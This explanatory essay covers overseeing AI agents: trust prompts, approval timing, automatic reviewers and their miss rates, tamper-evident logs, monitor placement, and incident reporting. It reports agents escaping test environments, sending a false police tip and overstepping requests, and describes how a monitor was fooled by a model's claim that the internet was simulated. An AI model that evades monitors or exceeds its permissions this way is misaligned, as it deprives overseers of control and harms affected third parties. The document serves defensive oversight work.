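Many coding tools seek broader approval by asking developers, when they open a project, whether they trust the folder. This prompt was disputed in October 2026, after the company Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, Anthropic and Microsoft had declined Forever's reports, citing the trust prompt. In their view, a developer who trusts a project has accepted what it may do.

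Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, said the tools are unusable without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the prompt therefore provides "zero protection". The companies' position has some logic, because a coding assistant often has to run a project's code and the developer is best placed to know where the project came from. But Anthropic declined Forever's report and accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. If both described the same flaw, the boundary is less clear than the companies suggest.

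The wording of these prompts also weakens the companies' case. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) compared four tools in May and found that all of them made "trust" the default answer. Google's Gemini CLI listed the helper programs that the project would start, so a careful reader could check them. Claude Code asked only whether the developer had created the project or trusted it. An earlier version had warned that the project could run code and let the developer trust the folder with its helper programs switched off.

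"Zero protection" is slightly too strong, because a developer who knows that a project came from a stranger can still refuse. But most of these prompts name only what the decision is about and ask for consent to unspecified future actions, so a "yes" is poor evidence that the developer accepted a particular action.

### When to ask

A system can ask for approval less often by asking only about risky actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a tool for scientific computing in which agents can read freely and edit files in the user's project folders. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because this could alter their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

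This approach needs somebody to sort actions by risk. When Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, a ban on one category of action would have missed 14% of the tools in it. Users may also put off the decision. Yan let one group of participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions (39.6%), a lower rate than among people who decided on each action separately. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that got through. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't support the idea that standing rules alone make people safer.

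People seem to pay more attention when they are asked once about a whole plan than when they are asked about each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are presumably about design preferences rather than safety. Still, a plan shows the purpose of each step, which a single command rarely does. But the agent may read something while carrying out the plan that makes the approved steps wrong.

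A fourth option is to let the agent act but delay the consequences or make them reversible. A mail program can hold each message for ten minutes, and an agent can work on a copy of the files. YoloFS, a system that Wu, Chen and colleagues tested, lets the agent make changes in a staging area and then shows the agent a summary so that it can reverse them. In tests where a project's tools secretly damaged files, harm occurred in 35.3% of tasks with YoloFS and 71.6% without any approval. In a broader test that included password leaks, which can't be reversed, YoloFS didn't help, with harm in 21.2% of tasks compared with 19.7%.

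| When to ask | Suitable actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | A few serious and permanent ones, such as large payments | People stop reading when there are many |
| Before risky actions | Mixed work in which most steps are harmless | Depends on sorting the actions correctly |
| Once, for the plan | Tasks with predictable steps | Conditions can change after approval |
| Afterwards, with an undo option | Edits to files that have a backup | Can't recall data or money |

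### How automatic reviewers work

An automatic reviewer is a second model or a classifier that reads a proposed action and then passes it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

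1. Fixed rules let through actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading files and editing those inside the project.
2. A classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer on everything else and leans towards blocking.
3. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

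The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because attackers can plant instructions in them. As a result, the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

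OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent Codex checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At 200 actions an hour, the user would be interrupted once every 17 hours instead of about 14 times an hour.

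### Published error rates

Reasoning makes auto mode less annoying but also more permissive. These are Anthropic's figures for an earlier version:

| Type of error | Quick answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked harmless actions (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed dangerous actions (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed data theft (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

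At 200 actions an hour, a 0.4% error rate means less than one needless block an hour. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

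Other tests give very different figures. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 12% of the attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. But in April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it missed 81% of the unsafe actions in a test of deliberately ambiguous requests. The reviewer never checks edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, so these rates may be out of date, but the test still suggests that auto mode is much better at recognising a plainly dangerous command than at working out what a vague request permits.

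Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. Testers still found ways to mislead it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a complement to a well-designed sandbox and monitoring.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automatic review is better than constant prompts. But he points out that automatic review still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers use.

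### When reviewer and agent share weaknesses

A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Two copies of one model may both misread an ambiguous request, and a page with false information can mislead any reviewer that relies on it. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because the main agent, which is trying to finish its task, may treat a refusal as one more obstacle. But separating the two roles doesn't give the reviewer different knowledge.

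People and models can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's study, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. Some commands apparently look harmless to both. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% with auto mode alone to only 89.6%.

Better evidence can help more than another opinion based on the same text. Caper, the system that Wu, Chen and colleagues developed, resembles Tether in running each command in a sandbox before keeping or discarding the changes. Where Tether applies fixed rules, Caper gives a language model a short report of what changed, and it tells the agent why if the model refuses. The researchers tested it on 102 tasks with hidden damage and 102 harmless versions that used identical requests and commands. The same reviewing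 model performed very differently with and without the report:

| Information for the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that caused harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with Caper's report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the reviewer could lower the risk only by blocking most harmless tasks too. A weaker reviewing model blocked far fewer harmless tasks when it had the report, but it didn't prevent more damage, so the model's quality still matters. Caper is also limited because a program may behave differently in the sandbox than it does later. The tests included no attackers who tried to exploit this.

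### Blocking in real time

Anthropic uses a stricter reviewer than auto mode to block escape attempts in its own evaluations. This classifier, described in August 2026, also looks for aggressive probing of the test environment and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, whereas auto mode would let the agent try another route. Ending the task makes sense in a test, where a false alarm wastes one run, but a customer could lose hours of work.

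An alert also helps only if someone takes it seriously. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers dismissed some of the valid warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

All these reviews take time. Caper's reviewing model needed a median of 3.2 seconds, and Yan's participants took about 8. A few seconds rarely matter when an agent is editing code, but an assistant in a live conversation may have to respond in under one second. There are then three possibilities:

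- **Faster review.** A fixed rule can check a number or a recipient in milliseconds, as AgentSpec does. This suits actions with clear limits, such as a heater setting, but a simple rule can't judge what the user meant.
- **Review in advance.** A person can approve a script or a range of permitted actions before the work starts, as laboratories do with lasers. This suits predictable work.
- **Review afterwards.** The agent acts at once and somebody checks the record later. This suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as turning a camera, but not reading a password aloud in a crowded room.

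Some actions are urgent, permanent and too dependent on circumstances for a rule or an advance approval to cover. An agent that can't wait for a reviewer shouldn't have permission to take them.

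## Logs, monitors and the time it takes to notice

Permissions, labels and reviewers all let some harmful actions through. The people responsible then depend on records to find out what the agent did and repair the damage. In several incidents during 2026, the relevant records existed for weeks or months before anyone looked at them.

### What a useful record contains

A basic log lists the model's inputs and its tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia argue that this misses the points at which many failures start, when information moves from one place to another. Examples are a web page entering the context, a note entering the agent's long-term memory and a summary replacing a long conversation. They want the harness to write a record each time, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. For an action such as a payment, a good set of records would cover:

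- what the agent had observed, where each piece of data came from and how far the harness trusted it
- what the model requested, with the exact arguments
- whose authority the request used, who approved it and how often the agent had already used that approval
- what changed as a result
- which earlier records the request drew on

The number of uses matters because an agent could otherwise submit the same £310 hotel claim twice on one approval.

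Existing logs often lack much of this. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed old agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. On a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases.

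Suppose Priya's company has an assistant that pays suppliers, and £240 meant for a printing firm goes to a stranger. With good records, the log might look like this:

| No. | Time | Event | Drew on | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:02 | Priya asks for a summary of new mail | – | Priya |
| 2 | Mon 09:02 | Assistant reads an email from an unknown sender about new bank details | 1 | Read mail |
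| 3 | Mon 09:03 | Assistant saves a note: "Printer's account ends in 881" | 2 | Write notes |
| 4 | Thu 14:10 | Priya asks the assistant to pay the printer's invoice | – | Priya |
| 5 | Thu 14:11 | Assistant reads the invoice: £240, account ending in 306 | 4 | Read mail |
| 6 | Thu 14:11 | Assistant retrieves the saved note | 3, 4 | Read notes |
| 7 | Thu 14:12 | Assistant requests a payment of £240 to the account ending in 881 | 4, 5, 6 | Payments up to £300 |
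| 8 | Thu 14:12 | Bank confirms the payment | 7 | – |

An investigator starts at record 8 and follows the links back. The amount in record 7 matches the invoice, but the account number matches the saved note, which came from a stranger's email three days earlier. Thursday's records contain no email from a stranger, so somebody who read only those might blame the model for choosing an unfamiliar account number. After deleting the note, the company can follow the links forward to look for anything else that drew on record 2 or 3, such as a second payment to the same account.

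The harness can record what was in the model's context but not what the model used, so a link doesn't prove that one item influenced another. In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues therefore mark some links only as candidates, where one item may have contributed to another. To test whether the note caused the wrong payment, the investigator could restart the model just before record 7 with the note removed. Anthropic used a similar method when it restarted Mythos 5 with edited text.

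The trail can also break when a conversation grows too long and the harness replaces the older part with a summary, as many harnesses do. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such summaries kept on average only 17% of the limits the user had set. A user who began with "don't pay anyone new without asking me" could find two hours later that the agent had paid someone new without asking. If the harness records each summary with a pointer to the text it replaced, an investigator can find where the instruction disappeared.

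Undoing an agent's step may not remove its effects, because the server that runs the model may store its calculations for earlier text to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which calculations left over from an abandoned step changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the text of that step was no longer in the request. An investigator who had only the text would not find the cause, so the record also has to identify the stored calculations.

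Shah and Kathrotia tested their own design on 240 runs with planted faults. The design's records identified the original causes and revealed violations that did not appear in ordinary logs. The checks that needed no language model took only microseconds. Faults that arise on their own may be harder to trace than planted ones.

### Protecting the log

An agent that can edit files might also edit its own log, by accident or because an attacker has steered it. The harness therefore has to keep the log where the agent can't change it. It can also chain the records together with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data and that changes if the data changes:

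*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*r<sub>i</sub>*, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the content of record *i*, *H* is the function that calculates the fingerprint, and *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the fingerprint of the previous record. If somebody alters the account number in record 3, *h*<sub>3</sub> changes, and so does every fingerprint after it.

Somebody who controls the whole log could change a record and recalculate all the later fingerprints, or delete the last few records, without breaking the chain. A company can guard against this by sending the newest fingerprint to an outside party every hour. If anyone later changed or deleted an older record, the chain would no longer match the outside copy. Wang and colleagues found that protection against tampering was reported for few of the systems they surveyed.

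False entries are another risk, because text from a web page can include a claim about its own source. In the study of replayed logs, one planted line stopped a simple source check from flagging most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to match each result to the tool call that produced it and ignore any claim in the text about its source.

A log also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the filters from blocking or logging dangerous exchanges. About 50,000 people had access to the models with this setting on, and nobody could find the dangerous exchanges afterwards without searching the raw transcripts. Separate switches for blocking and logging would have allowed logging to continue while blocking was off.

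### Where to put a monitor

A monitor may work from the harness's records or collect its own. This table compares three positions, using the £240 payment as the example:

| Position | What the monitor receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the harness and its tools | The payment request, with the amount and account number | Priya's instructions and the history of the note |
| Inside the harness | The payment request, Priya's instructions, the note and the bank's reply | Independent evidence of what happened on the computer |
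| Operating system | A program connecting to the bank's server | The amount, the account and the reason for the payment |

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compared eight arrangements of such controls and found that no single position both covers an agent's actions broadly and reveals what those actions mean. Their live tests exercised only four of the 15 kinds of path they had identified, so much of the comparison is based on analysis of the designs.

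Comparing records from two positions can reveal activity that one of them missed. If the operating system records a connection at 14:12 and the harness has no matching request, someone should investigate. These comparisons take some work because the operating system also records programs unrelated to the agent. The guardscope software runs a fixed set of actions under controlled conditions and compares what a control reported with what the operating system recorded. A company can use it to check a supplier's claims about coverage before relying on them.

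A monitor that receives more context can also be easier to mislead. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the records of its three main hacking incidents. One kind, which reviews finished runs and reads the model's reasoning, caught two of the incidents but missed the Mythos 5 case. It missed that case because the model had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, and the monitor accepted this and treated the harm as unreal. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would also have blocked two of the three. Newer monitors that work during a run caught the behaviour reliably, although Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran the test.

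Investigators still need the model's written reasoning so they can compare it with what the model did. But a monitor that looks for harm should give more weight to the tool calls and their results.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Serious incidents are so rare that they are hard to find in stored records. After Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in in August, it searched about 481 million transcripts, each the record of a run, from its hacking specialists, evaluations, training environments and other sources. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

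The first stage flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. There were four incidents, so that is 2.3 million flags per incident. One incident consisted of four separate runs, so there were seven runs to find, with about 1.3 million flags for each.

The first stage therefore removed 98% of the material, but a flag alone was very weak evidence of a break-in, because an agent has many harmless reasons to mention a web address. Reviewing the flagged transcripts by hand at one minute each would have taken about 153,000 hours, or some 85 years for one full-time employee. Runs that lasted many hours would have needed much more than a minute each.

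The second stage has to be extremely accurate as well as fast. If it raised a false alarm on one harmless transcript in 1,000, the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged would produce about 9,200 false alarms along with the seven real cases. Without the first stage, the second would have to review all 481 million transcripts and would raise about 481,000 false alarms.

Anthropic's July search was much smaller, covering roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a January incident for a different reason. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, including the one containing that incident. Anthropic noticed the gap only while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that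 evaluates AI models and is investigating the incidents independently.

Even a perfect reviewer can't find an incident in a transcript it never receives. Selecting transcripts by whether the tests were expected to have internet access was especially risky, because the incidents happened when people were wrong about which tests had it. The later search avoided this problem by looking for signs of internet access in the transcripts themselves.

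The larger search could still have missed something. It found all four known incidents, but that is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 53%, even if those four were a random sample of all such incidents. They probably weren't, since known cases are likely to be easier to find. Anthropic published the result on 9 September and discovered the false police tip 19 days later. The tip was far less severe than a break-in, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's report, but it shows how much a search's results depend on what people set it up to find.

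The Next Web points out that almost no other developer could run a search of this size. A smaller company would do better to record, at the start of each run, which outside addresses the agent can actually reach. It could then find the runs with live access without searching the rest.

### The delay before anyone knows

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the agent submitted the tip at 11:27 pm on 18 July, that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and that the company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police.

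The police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal. The complaint is fair, but the delay in finding the tip and the delay in reporting it need different remedies. The police would still have waited 72 days if Anthropic had told them within an hour of finding the tip. Faster review would have shortened the wait much more. It could also have prevented a repeat, because Anthropic stopped the automated test that produced the tip only after it found the problem. The January break-in took longer to find, about seven months.

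How quickly someone needs to notice an incident depends on the harm. A thief can use a leaked password within minutes, and a false tip can send a detective to the wrong person within days, but a company can still pay an overdue fee for a public database later. If incidents happen at random times and a company reviews its records every *T* days, an incident waits *T*/2 days on average for the next review. With weekly reviews, the average wait is 3.5 days and the longest is seven, provided that reviewers recognise the incident the first time they see it. That is soon enough for the unpaid fee but far too late for the leaked password, which a monitor needs to catch during the run.

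### Recognising an agent from outside

The police had the false tip in their system from the start, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Officials didn't explain why their software had treated it as spam. The blank contact fields didn't show that the tip was false, since a frightened witness might also leave them blank.

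A website usually receives a network address, a line of text that names the browser, and whatever the visitor types or clicks. An agent using an ordinary browser can send the same details as a person. If it is logged in to a user's account, the website will record its actions as the user's. The site's owner may notice unusual speed or a data centre's address, but neither proves that the visitor is an agent.

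The simplest remedy is an *agent identifier*, a label in each request that names the agent and the company running it. But any program can omit the label or copy another company's. A *signed request* is harder to fake. The company keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the signed parts. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, sets out one way to do this.

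If agents had signed their requests, the Philadelphia police could have blocked them from the tip form or put their tips in a separate queue. The police could also have contacted Anthropic in July. A run number in the request would have let Anthropic go straight to the right transcript, and would have linked the police's record of the tip to the company's record of why the agent sent it.

A dishonest operator could leave out the signature, so an unsigned request wouldn't prove that a person sent it. A signature also identifies the company behind an agent without proving that the user authorised the action. If websites blocked every signed agent, they would shut out a blind person's assistant along with careless test programs, and honest companies would have a reason to stop signing. A permanent number for each user would also let websites follow that person from site to site. Using a new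 number for every run, which only the company can connect to a user, would avoid most of this privacy risk.

### Who must be told

On 9 October, the US government's Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies report incidents involving their models. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) describes the force as a new government unit for overseeing AI development and safety. In its full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the force says companies must disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and take measures to prevent a repeat. It calls the process "not optional".

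The demand covers all AI companies, but the statement doesn't define an incident, explain what "immediately" means or mention a penalty. A company could reasonably wonder whether it must report every form an agent submits by mistake. The visa applications and police tip that prompted the demand had little effect, which suggests the threshold is low.

The statement also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organisations and the public, and these aims can conflict. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, but it left most of the organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Putting the organisations first seems sensible while a flaw is still open, but there is less reason to withhold the details once they have fixed it.

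Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the most severe cases. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so the date for a particular system may have changed.

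Article 55 of the EU AI Act places a separate duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.

The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A false tip in a spam folder would almost certainly not qualify. Reports go to public authorities, so these rules alone don't guarantee that the owner of an affected website learns of an incident.

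The Next Web identifies a weakness in such duties, which begin only when a company knows of an incident. If a 15-day deadline had covered the police tip, Anthropic's nine days would have met it, even though the police heard about the tip 81 days after the agent sent it. A company that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls, but that requirement would have the same gap. To close it, a law would also have to require companies to review their records at set intervals.

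### The privacy of complete logs

A log of everything an agent observes includes private information. The conference assistant's log would include its user's passport number and old visa application, and a log covering a whole company's assistants would hold such details for every employee. A thief who broke into that log could steal them all without attacking any of the agents. Investigators and automatic reviewers also have to read private material in the logs they check. Anthropic's search dealt largely with its own tests and training, and a search of the same size through customers' conversations would be much harder to justify.

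Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as *keyed hashes*, fingerprints that depend on a secret key as well as on the data. The key protects short identifiers, which are easy to guess. Somebody who finds the ordinary hash of a four-digit code can hash all 10,000 possible codes to see which one matches, but if the hash is keyed, they also need the key. An investigator can still tell that two records refer to the same item, because its keyed hash is the same in both. The full text goes into a separate store with encryption or restricted access.

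This protects the links better than the content, because investigators often need the text itself. It also limits how soon a company can delete records. Shah and Kathrotia say the harness must keep the part of a conversation that produced a saved note for as long as the note exists. In the printer example, that means keeping the record of Monday's email until somebody deletes the note about the account, which could take years. Deleting old notes regularly would let the company delete more of its log too.

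Sensor data makes it much harder to keep useful logs while protecting people's privacy. Smart glasses that gave a model one picture per second for 12 hours would produce 43,200 pictures a day, many of them showing people who never agreed to appear. A hash of each picture takes up little space and can be used later to confirm that the model received a particular picture, but it can't be used to find out what the picture showed. A written description would expose less than the picture, but if the model wrote it, it would repeat the model's mistakes.

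The glasses could instead hold the last 30 seconds in temporary memory and save them only when the assistant takes an action with real consequences, such as sending a message. That would preserve the evidence for most wrong actions and discard nearly everything else. It would fail when the assistant should have spoken but didn't, because silence wouldn't trigger a save. A blind user who wasn't warned about an open manhole would have to press a button within 30 seconds to keep the evidence.

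A laboratory has much less reason to discard its records. A thermometer read every five seconds produces 17,280 readings a day, which take up almost no space and reveal very little about anyone. The laboratory can keep them all, so if the cells die, someone can check when the readings began to drift.
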